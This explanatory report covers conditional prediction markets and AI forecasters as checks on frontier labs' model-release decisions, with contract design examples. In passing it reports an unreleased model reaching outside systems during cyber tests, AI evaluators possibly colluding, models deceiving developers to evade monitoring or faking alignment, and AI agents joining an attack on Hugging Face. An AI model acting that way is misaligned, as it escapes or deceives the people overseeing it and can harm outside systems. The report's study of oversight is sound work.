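# Conditional decision markets as a check on AI labs' release decisions

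## How a conditional market works and what an AI release decision involves

A conditional decision market is a betting market meant to inform a decision. Traders bet on an outcome, but their bets count only if a particular party makes a particular decision. Otherwise, they get their money back. In the case of AI, the decision would be whether a company releases a new frontier model (one of the most capable AI models), and the outcome would be some serious harm in the following months. The prices would show how likely traders think that harm is with and without the release. Some researchers propose such markets, or forecasts with the same structure, as a check on AI labs' release decisions.

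### The contract and the called-off bet

The simplest prediction market trades a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose the contract trades at 10 cents. Someone who gives the event a 15% chance expects to gain by buying, and someone who gives it 5% expects to gain by selling. Their orders move the price until the two sides balance, which is why people read a price of 10 cents as a probability of about 10%. This reading is approximate because fees, interest and traders' dislike of risk also shift the price. The economist Robin Hanson concedes in *Futarchy* that markets with high trading costs seem to misprice long shots. Platforms such as Kalshi and Polymarket sell yes-no contracts like this on many kinds of events. The Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* describes these platforms as having taken off in the United States in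 recent years.

In a conditional market, trades count only if a stated condition is met. Otherwise, the operator cancels every trade and returns the stakes, an arrangement known as a called-off bet. In a hypothetical example, a contract pays $1 if a serious AI incident, as the contract defines one, happens during the coming year, and it counts only if the lab releases a certain model. At a price of 10 cents, a trader who puts the chance of an incident, given a release, at 15% buys 100 contracts for $10. The seller puts up the remaining $90.

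| What happens | Buyer (staked $10) | Seller (staked $90) |
|---|---|---|
| The lab releases the model and an incident follows | collects $100, a gain of $90 | loses $90 |
| The lab releases the model and no incident follows | loses $10 | gains $10 |
| The lab holds the model back | gets $10 back | gets $90 back |

The last row makes the price conditional. By the buyer's estimate, the bet is worth 0.15 × $90 − 0.85 × $10 = $5 on average if the lab releases the model, and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who thinks there is a 50% chance of release therefore expects to make $2.50, and one who thinks there is a 10% chance expects to make 50 cents. The chance of release changes how much the bet is worth, but not which side a trader should take.

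The same thing in symbols: a buyer at price *p* gains 1 − *p* with probability P(incident and release), and loses *p* with probability P(no incident and release). The expected gain comes to P(incident and release) − *p* × P(release). It is zero when

*p* = P(incident and release) / P(release)

and that ratio is the definition of the probability of an incident given a release.

### Joint contracts

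The possibility of a refund ties up traders' profits. Suppose the price in the example rises to 20 cents and the buyer sells all 100 contracts for $20, an apparent profit of $10. If the lab then holds the model back, the operator has to undo both trades and the profit disappears, so the operator cannot let the buyer withdraw that $10 or bet it elsewhere until the lab decides. Bailey (2025) argues in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, a post on the prediction platform Manifold, that this lock-up makes people less likely to trade.

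Bailey's alternative does away with refunds. The operator issues four contracts, one for each combination of decision and outcome, and each pays $1 if its combination comes true. Exactly one of the four will pay, so a complete set is always worth $1, and traders can exchange $1 for a set or a set for $1 at any time. With invented prices:

| | Incident | No incident | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 6.0¢ | 54.0¢ | 60.0¢ |
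| Hold | 1.6¢ | 38.4¢ | 40.0¢ |

None of these contracts is conditional, but the conditional probabilities can be calculated by division. P(incident | release) is 6 / 60, or 10%, and P(incident | hold) is 1.6 / 40, or 4%.

A trader can still place the original bet. The trader spends $4 of a $10 stake on ten of each hold contract, which guarantees $10 back if the lab holds the model, and the other $6 on 100 "release and incident" contracts at 6 cents each. The payoffs are $100, nothing or $10, the same as in the first table. The difference appears when the trader wants to exit. If the conditional price doubles to 20% and the trader reverses the bet, the trader is left with a claim to $10 if the lab releases the model. At a 60% chance of release, the trader can sell that claim immediately for about $6.

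Joint contracts have drawbacks. They put a public number on the chance of a release, and Bailey worries that few people will trade the contracts for an option that looks unlikely. When a release is unlikely, small price changes also have a large effect on the estimated risk. If a release had only a 5% chance, a 10% risk of an incident would put the "release and incident" contract at half a cent. A half-cent rise in that contract, with the price of a release unchanged, would double the apparent risk to 20%.

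### The release branch and the hold branch

The useful number is the gap between the prices in two branches of a market on whether a serious AI incident will happen. Bets in the release branch count only if the lab releases the model, and bets in the hold branch count only if the lab holds it back. In the invented figures, the release price is 10% and the gap is 6 percentage points. The release price is of little use by itself because some serious incidents would happen anyway, through other companies' systems. Hanson sets up the same pair for a military decision in his slides *Conditional Markets*, comparing the chance of war if troops move with the chance of war if they stay.

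The outcome must be able to occur in both the release and hold branches. A contract on harm "caused by the released model" would fix the hold price at zero by definition, even though an unreleased model can also cause harm. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The contract should count such events in the hold branch.

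The gap also doesn't show whether a release is a mistake, because an incident contract prices only the harm, and someone still has to weigh that against the benefit. Six extra points of risk may be acceptable for a model that speeds up medical research but not for one that mostly writes advertising copy.

Two kinds of probability matter when reading such prices. The conditional probability P(A|B) is how likely A is, given the news that B happened. The causal probability P(A|do(B)) is how likely A is if someone intervenes to bring B about, regardless of what would otherwise have decided B. For example, rain is more likely on a day when people are carrying umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas does not cause rain. For a release, P(incident | release) includes whatever the news of the release reveals about the model and the lab, while P(incident | do(release)) isolates the effect of releasing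 the model. A decision maker wants the causal probability, and Hanson and his critics disagree about how closely a conditional price tracks it.

### Where the idea comes from

Hanson put the proposal online on April 25, 1996. *Policy Markets* uses that year's US presidential election as its example. An operator takes bets on war and calls them off unless Bill Clinton wins, so the odds give the chance of war under Clinton. A second set of bets, called off if Clinton wins, gives the chance of war under someone else. The difference between the two chances bears directly on how to vote. The post also includes the four joint contracts, with "Clinton and war" in place of "release and incident".

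Thirty years later, in *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) calls the idea a simple combination of two older ones: that speculative markets are good at pooling information, and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. As evidence for the first, *Futarchy* cites racetrack odds that improve on experts' predictions and betting markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. Those questions recur often and are answered quickly. Serious AI incidents are rarer, so this evidence applies only partly to them.

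An article called "Decision Markets" followed in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 1999. Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the name "futarchy", for the same idea applied to government, came soon afterwards. Under futarchy, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law whenever a betting market clearly estimated that it would raise that measure. This goes well beyond the 1996 post, in which prices inform people who can ignore them. An AI lab could adopt the advisory version without adopting futarchy. Few organisations have tried either. Hanson blames the politics of decision-making inside them, and reports that trials have begun only in the last few years.

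### How labs decide on releases in late 2026

Frontier labs make these decisions largely under rules they wrote themselves. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for instance at helping to make biological weapons, at which the company promises stronger protections. Nine state conditions under which they would halt a deployment. The companies typically test their models during training and before and after deployment.

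Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. A committee of the board oversees the process and has the authority to delay a major release over safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025). The framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

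Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the top threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, explains that this means the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response but still released the model. Just over a week later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, described Astra as the most capable model OpenAI had released publicly.

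Anthropic leaves more to judgement. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Those two bodies must give explicit approval only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The current version drops that commitment, on the grounds that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic does commit to delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no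 competitor is close. In cases its listed commitments don't cover, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

The US government also tests models before their public release, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participation is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and the James Madison Institute notes that many of the other leading labs joined in May 2026. An executive order in June set up a 30-day window for early government access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. This arrangement is also voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

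In practice, officials have had more say than that. Within days of the order, the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released; the Brennan Center (2026) calls the episode chaotic. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The White House finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, CBS News reported in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name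 only.

### What a hold can mean, and who could use a price

A lab that does not release a model in full can delay the release, limit who has access, or add safeguards and then release the model, as OpenAI did with Astra. Google limited access on September 30, 2026, when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Employees may be using the model in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment.

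This is a practical problem for a conditional market. If traders had bet on incidents "if Google releases Gemini 4 Argon", the operator would have had to decide whether access for vetted experts counted as a release, which would let the bets stand, or a hold, which would refund everyone. The contract has to define a release in advance. It could instead treat restricted access as a third option with its own branch, but that takes six joint contracts instead of four and spreads the same traders across more contracts.

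A lab's staff could compare the market price with their own estimate while they draft a risk assessment. A board could use the price as a second opinion, since directors get most of what they know about a model from the executives they oversee. OpenAI's committee can delay a release if the price is worrying, but Anthropic's board ordinarily hears of a decision after the executives have made it, so it would have to watch the market beforehand. Government officials could consult the price during the 30-day window and ask for a staged release if the gap between the branches looked too wide.

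The public has no part in any of these procedures and has reason to want an estimate that does not come from the lab. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026 that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanson's 1996 argument began from a similar distrust. People discount experts who may have an interest in the answer, he argued, whereas a trader who distorts the truth loses money. But outside traders have not seen the lab's unpublished test results, so the price will leave out much of what the lab knows unless the lab discloses more or people who have seen the results also trade.

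## What has been proposed and tried for frontier AI

No AI lab, regulator or exchange appears to have run, or promised to run, a market forecasting incidents if a model is released. As of early December 2026, there are a handful of proposals, one forecasting exercise at OpenAI and one small trial with real conditional markets. They differ most in how much power they give the forecast over decisions.

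A price can play four roles. Suppose a market puts the chance of a serious incident at 10% if a model is released and 4% if it is not. The two figures can be published information, posted on a website for anyone to cite. They can be advice to the people deciding on the release, who may overrule it. They can be a tripwire that starts an agreed procedure, such as an audit or a pause, when they cross a threshold. Or they can be part of a binding rule that requires the lab to hold the model back if, say, the gap exceeds five percentage points. The more a decision depends on the price, the more harm a wrong price does, and the more reason people have to distort it.

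### Published prices

A short forum post, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, argues for publication. Its author suggests subsidising important markets so that the public and policymakers can follow what happens inside the labs, since prices may reveal what insiders know. As evidence that prices can influence large decisions, the post cites the replacement of Joe Biden as a presidential candidate in 2024. The author also warns that markets could leak dangerous information and that people who expect leaks may change their behaviour for the worse. For example, staff might stop writing down their worries.

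The most detailed proposal for published prices concerns economic outcomes, not releases. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, call on AI labs, large technology companies and philanthropists to fund markets on how AI will affect work. Traders would bet on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. The contracts would settle on official US statistics, which cover about 830 occupations. Students could check the prices before choosing a degree, and governments could check them before paying for retraining. None of these bets is conditional on a lab's decision, so the prices would not show whether a model should be released.

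They also want contracts on AI capabilities, such as scores on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. They find Polymarket's current AI questions, such as which company will have the best model by the end of June, too coarse. If traders expected capabilities to rise quickly and employment to change slowly, the difference would show how long they think AI takes to spread through the economy.

Fradkin and colleagues think such markets need outside money because few firms want to hedge against AI's effects on jobs and because long bets tie up funds that could earn interest elsewhere. Sponsors would therefore pay people to make trading easier, but Fradkin and colleagues do not know how much money it would take to get informative prices. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* raises the possibility of funding 100 questions about AI on Polymarket with $1 million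 of liquidity each. Its author, who works at the risk-forecasting group Sentinel, thinks this would be worth doing but that more targeted spending would achieve more for less money.

Fradkin and colleagues' standards for a good contract are hard to meet in a market on AI incidents. They reject contracts that turn on what AI "caused", because nobody can observe the same world without AI. They also distrust any data series that relies on one company's voluntary disclosures, and the public may learn of an incident inside a lab only if the lab reports it.

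### Forecasts as advice

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the launch's timing, its publicity and how the company sold the model would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would speed up AI development more widely. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly because of the same concern. It described its forecasting methods as experimental.

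The exercise resembled a decision market in that the forecasters compared the same outcome under different choices. But that outcome was the pace of the AI race, not harm from the model. The comparison also cannot be fully checked, because GPT-4 was launched only once.

### Abaluck's tripwire

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck wants regulators to act on forecasts, which could give earlier warning than many existing proposals. He points out that these proposals, like the labs' own capability thresholds, take effect only once a model has shown a dangerous ability. By then, a dangerous change may already have happened in some capability that nobody measured.

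The scheme starts with a government agency or its contractor building several AI forecasters, which Abaluck calls evaluators, on top of frontier models. The evaluators would get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier lab. If a version of Anthropic's Claude read all of OpenAI's code, for example, Anthropic might learn how to copy it, so the evaluators would run in secure environments with no outgoing network connection. The only outputs would be their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

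Each evaluator independently estimates the chance of specific dangerous events if the lab's planned work goes ahead. For example, evaluators might estimate the chance of a biological disaster within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab deploys its next model, or the chance of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Abaluck wants each question to be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi.

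The condition keeps the forecast from depending on the decision it is meant to inform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 12% if the lab deploys the model and 2% if it pauses. An evaluator that thinks regulators are 90% likely to impose a pause would put the overall risk at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. Regulators who see 3% might then allow the deployment, which would raise the risk to 12%. A forecast that assumes deployment would have given them the 12% figure.

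The results go onto a dashboard, and a rule chosen beforehand combines them into a headline figure. Abaluck suggests that this figure could be the largest of the individual risks. That rule is simple, but it can understate the total risk when there are several dangers. If two independent disasters have chances of 6% and 5%, the headline figure is 6%, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94 × 0.95, or nearly 11%.

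Abaluck proposes that regulators step in when the headline forecast crosses a threshold. He thinks the most natural response is to pause further frontier development for an extensive audit. Labs above a certain size would also need authorisation for training runs and deployments whose forecast risk was too high. He leaves the exact threshold to later work, but considers a 10% chance of human extinction within a year clearly enough for immediate action.

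Regulators can use the same forecasts to decide when to end the pause. The evaluators forecast the risk if work resumed, and the pause ends once that forecast has fallen for a fixed period. They don't use the risk during the pause, because the pause itself may be keeping it low. In practice, the forecast would fall only if something changed in the meantime, such as the lab's safeguards or what the auditors know about the model.

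All this depends on the evaluators seeing the real records. Abaluck proposes regular audits and penalties for concealment that range from fines to criminal liability. He also notes that AI models might collude, and suggests using evaluators of different origins without telling the labs which ones are used.

Abaluck relies mainly on AI forecasters because they can update often and cover many events, whereas a market needs enough trading in every contract. The evaluators would use prices from public prediction markets as one input. Labs could also run internal markets and give employees seed money that they must use for trading.

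The dashboard has no forecasts conditional on holding the model back. Abaluck's sample contract partly compensates by counting only disasters to which the model contributed. He concedes that counterfactual forecasts, which compare the risk under different regulatory responses, would in principle be more useful for decisions, but he does without them because they would depend heavily on the details of each response. He argues that regulators can learn from a high conditional forecast that they need to do something, but not what to do.

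### How well AI systems forecast

Abaluck's evidence that AI could do this job comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. Lower is better. An 80% forecast for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

In autumn 2025, the best AI model on the benchmark was GPT-4.5, with a score of 0.101 (lower is better). GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.131. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, scored 0.081. The scores adjust for question difficulty because the models and people answered different questions.

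Abaluck extended the comparison to 2026. People had answered only one set of questions, in July 2024, so he used overlapping models to put the two periods on a common scale. For instance, GPT-4.1 consistently scored 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the six rounds that included both. He found a statistically significant improvement since 2024 (p = 0.013). The best models roughly matched the public's median forecast but were still behind superforecasters.

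That last finding was soon out of date. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute planned a new round for the autumn. A separate contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which uses current human forecasts, produced a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points.

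These results are less reassuring for Abaluck's purpose than they look, partly because entrants in ForecastBench's main tournament see a recent market price before they answer questions from prediction platforms. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), compared 527 entries with the prices the entrants had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, scoring 76.6 and 75.6 on an index where higher is better and copying the price earns about 71.

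ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the same index when they weren't given the market price, barely above the 50 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. An evaluator asked about a biological disaster after a particular release would probably have no good market price to use. It should still do better than those baseline models, which had neither search tools nor a lab's private records, but no published score shows how much better.

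The questions are also conditional, which makes them harder for AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), a review of the field from November, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI forecasters on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought that AI still trailed top superforecasters on such questions. The institute is also using *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a model release.

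Both human and machine forecasters are weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. Forecasters who underestimate how quickly models improve may also underestimate how much harm people could do by misusing the next model.

Before regulators rely on the evaluators, Abaluck wants to test whether the evaluators' inside information lets them beat superforecasters and public markets. They would predict more frequent events, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. Until the evaluators match superforecasters, human forecasts would supplement theirs. These tests would catch a bad evaluator fairly quickly, but a good record on release dates is only weak evidence of skill at predicting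 disasters.

*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposes tripwires that release money instead of stopping anything. Funders would commit the money in advance and pay it out when a trusted forecast reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. A funder who doubts that an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause over $1 billion in damage might still promise $100 million for defences against one. A false alarm would cost money, but it would not delay a useful model.

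### The Geodesic trial

Geodesic, an AI safety startup, went further and used market prices to make a decision, though a much smaller one than a model release. In autumn 2025 it used conditional markets to choose research projects for MARS, a mentoring programme in Cambridge for people entering the field. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes this as, to the company's knowledge, the first public use of futarchy to pick concrete research projects.

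Geodesic put forward nine projects in three groups, one group for each set of mentors. For every project, traders on Manifold, which uses play money, estimated the chances of five outcomes if Geodesic chose it:

- a post on the forum LessWrong within six months that gains at least 50 upvotes
- at least 150 upvotes, if there is such a post
- a paper online within nine months
- acceptance at a leading machine learning conference, if there is a paper
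- at least ten citations within a year, if there is a paper

Geodesic averaged the five probabilities, took the highest-scoring project in each group, and then cancelled the bets on the others. Anyone could trade, including the mentors. Trading was due to last about two weeks, until 12 October.

Bailey, the advocate of joint contracts, spotted a flaw in the averaging. Three of the five outcomes have their own conditions, and a project that rarely produces a paper can still score well on what would happen if it did. Bailey's example, leaving out the forum posts, works like this:

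| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Paper online | 80% | 20% |
| Accepted, if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Ten citations, if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Average used for the choice | 60% | 73% |
| Actual chance of an accepted paper | 40% | 20% |

Geodesic confirmed that its rule would choose Project B, although Project A is twice as likely to produce an accepted paper. It kept the rule because people could see at a glance which project was leading, and because it thought such extreme cases unlikely. A release market could go wrong in the same way if it averaged the chance of an incident with the chance that an incident would be severe if it happened.

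Another reader asked whether Geodesic would choose some projects at random, which can help separate a project's effect from the reasons for choosing it. Geodesic declined, arguing that the projects were similar enough and that the usual distortions should not arise when the market determines the choice and the mentors trade in it. Yet another reader feared that using upvotes as a measure would tempt people to manipulate them. Geodesic replied that it would cancel any market if someone seriously manipulated its outcome.

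The three projects chosen through the markets were on whether models that fake good behaviour in training keep their original goals, whether language models can monitor their own internal processes, and whether models resist applying what they learn to tasks that humans cannot oversee well. The organiser who posts as JasonB confirmed the choices and said the markets would stay locked until their outcomes were known.

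Geodesic does not appear to have published any settled results. Work began on 1 December 2025, so the deadlines for a forum post and a paper passed in June and September 2026, but the citation counts could take until September 2027. The full results will cover at most 15 outcomes, all from the three chosen projects. They can show whether the traders' probabilities were roughly right, but not whether the markets picked the best projects, because nobody will see how the other six would have done under the same mentors.

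## Writing a contract on incidents after a release

An appendix to Abaluck's proposal lists five things a contract must specify: the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the geographic scope, and the model's causal role. Abaluck specifies each one for a biological disaster after OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7. The table compares that example with a draft for a pair of markets on an invented lab, Alder, and its next model, Alder 5.

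| Part | Abaluck's example | The Alder 5 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Release branch: between 1 and 7 March 2027, Alder lets anyone who signs up use Alder 5, or publishes it for download. Hold branch: Alder has done neither by the end of 7 March |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | At least one incident involving any model Alder has built, in which ten people die, damage reaches $100 million, or the model breaks into an outside organisation's live systems that nobody told it to attack |
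| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | The incident happens between 8 March and 7 September 2027 and becomes public by 7 March 2028 |
| Scope | Worldwide | Worldwide, whoever is running the model |
| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 is a "but-for or substantial contributing factor" | The model's output or actions were a material part of how the incident happened |
| Who rules | Not specified | Three judges, named in advance and barred from trading, rule yes or no by 7 April 2028 |

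Fradkin and colleagues give four conditions for a workable contract: outsiders can check the outcome, the data keep appearing in the same form until the contract ends, no trader can cheaply change the result, and enough people care to trade. Their example of a bad contract is a bet on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030. The cause would be hard to prove, someone with a few million dollars could distort the sales of one product, and few people would trade the contract.

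The Alder draft should attract interest, but it is easy to game because one person with a grudge could set up a break-in. A contract on employment across a whole occupation avoids this problem, since nobody can move that to win a bet. Raising the severity bar makes gaming harder, but it also makes the event rarer and the price harder to judge. Abaluck's bar of a million deaths is so high that traders have little history to go on, and the winners might struggle to collect.

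### The condition and the deadline

Abaluck's condition is a release without safeguards such as refusal training, customer checks and tiered access. If OpenAI adopted two of the three, traders could argue over whether their bets counted. The Alder draft covers only access, which anyone can check by trying to sign up.

Borrowing a legal definition of release would not help much. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. One outside customer is enough to meet that definition, so Google's limited launch of Gemini 4 Argon was probably a deployment under SB 53, but the Alder draft would count it as a hold.

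If Alder releases the model before 1 March, the operator refunds everyone. If Alder releases it after 7 March, bets in the hold branch stay in force. The hold price therefore reflects the risk of not releasing the model now. If traders expect a delay of only two weeks, the two prices will be almost the same. The operator could instead refund the hold bets whenever Alder released the model. But then those bets would count only if Alder kept holding the model, perhaps because its testers had found something alarming, and that would distort the price.

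Both branches cover the same six months. Abaluck's contract ends on a fixed date, so a release at the start of January 2028 leaves 17 months for a disaster to happen, and a release at the end of May leaves 12. Traders would have to guess the release date as well as the risk.

### Any incident, a count or a rate

The Alder contract pays the same for one incident as for twenty, so it is simple to settle, but it becomes uninformative once incidents are common. A contract covering every lab's models could reach that point quickly. Suppose other labs' models have a 90% chance of a qualifying incident during the six months, and Alder's have a 10% chance with the release and a 4% chance without it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91% with the release and 1 − 0.1 × 0.96 = 90.4% without it. The release now makes a difference of 0.6 points instead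 of six, which traders could easily miss.

A contract on the number of incidents avoids this ceiling. It could pay 5 cents for each of the first twenty incidents. The judges would then have to decide what counts as a separate incident. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which judges could count as one incident or 700.

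The contract could also pay on a rate, such as incidents per billion sessions. Labs might prefer this, since a popular model will be involved in more incidents simply because more people use it. But a rate can fall while the total rises. In this invented example, the incidents are minor ones, and every extra session with Alder's models comes from a customer who leaves another lab:

| Over six months | Alder holds | Alder releases |
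|---|---|---|
| Sessions with Alder's models | 2 billion | 10 billion |
| Incidents per billion sessions | 2 | 1 |
| **Incidents, Alder's models** | **4** | **10** |
| Sessions with other labs' models | 20 billion | 12 billion |
| Incidents per billion sessions | 3 | 3 |
| **Incidents, other labs' models** | **60** | **36** |
| **Incidents, all models** | **64** | **46** |

Alder's incident rate halves, but its total more than doubles. Across all labs, the total falls from 64 to 46 because customers have moved to a safer model. A regulator who saw only Alder's total would want to stop a release that reduces incidents overall. If Alder's extra sessions were all new instead of coming from other labs, those labs would still have 60 incidents, and the release would raise the overall total from 64 to 70.

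The best measure of harm to the public is the total across all labs, but Alder's part in that total is hard to detect unless the release is large. The rate is also hard to verify, because only the lab knows how many sessions it has served and what it counts as a session. The Alder draft uses a yes-or-no contract on one lab's models. This contract will miss any harm that moves between labs, so a sponsor who could afford it would add a second pair of markets on the total for all models.

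### The model's part in the harm

Under a "but-for" test, a model caused a disaster if the disaster would not have happened without it. To apply the test, judges have to imagine what an attacker without the model would have done with textbooks, a search engine or a rival's model. The test also fails when an attacker gets the same complete instructions from two models, because either would have been enough and so neither is a but-for cause. Abaluck's alternative, a "substantial contributing factor" test, would count both as causes, but judges would then have to decide what is substantial.

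Existing contracts have the same difficulty. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on Manifold, counts only a single event that would not have happened without the AI. Each death counts as $10 million in losses. The question's creator later clarified that a disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the AI is only a research assistant. That would exclude an attack by a terrorist who used a chatbot to work out how to grow a pathogen, which is one of the main dangers labs test their models for.

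The same question provides for refunds in some borderline cases, which changes what the price means. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, 10 contain a clear incident, 10 a disputed one and 80 none. With refunds for the disputed cases, the fair price is 10 / 90, or about 11%, even if most people would call all 20 events incidents. The Alder judges therefore have to answer yes or no.

Commenters argued about this on another Manifold question, ProjectVictory's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*. One reader objected that nothing would ever meet a standard of "directly and unambiguously" caused, and that the result would reflect the person judging more than AI. ProjectVictory replied that official confirmation of the AI's direct involvement would be enough, without proof that the incident could not have happened otherwise. The Alder draft uses a similar rule. Investigators can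 usually establish from logs what a model did, although those logs often belong to the lab.

A weaker causal test does less harm with two branches, because incidents that would happen anyway raise both prices and cancel out in the gap between them. They don't cancel completely, because more people use the model after a release, including criminals who would otherwise have used a competitor's. If the release price is 10%, with three of those points due to incidents involving these criminals, and the hold price is 4%, the gap is six points but the release has added only three points of risk.

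### Which reports to rely on

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, without permission, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means that a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds
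- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four categories. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

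The EU relies on a voluntary code of practice. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must report, for example, if a model "causes or is reasonably suspected to have caused" serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Reasonable suspicion is easier for judges to apply than proof. But the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, finds that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

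| Source | Deadline for a report | What traders can see |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No individual reports; an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the lab determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident happened; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No individual reports; an anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
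| EU code of practice | Depends on severity | Reports go to regulators |
| Public incident databases | None | Every entry |
| Panel of judges | Set by the contract | The ruling and the reasons |

Both state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a contract cannot simply pay out when a lab files a report. The yearly summaries won't name labs, so they might be enough to settle a contract on all labs together, but not one on Alder alone.

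The definitions may also change while a contract is running. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law after the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend yearly updates to terms such as "frontier model". A contract that uses a legal definition should therefore quote the wording in force when trading opens.

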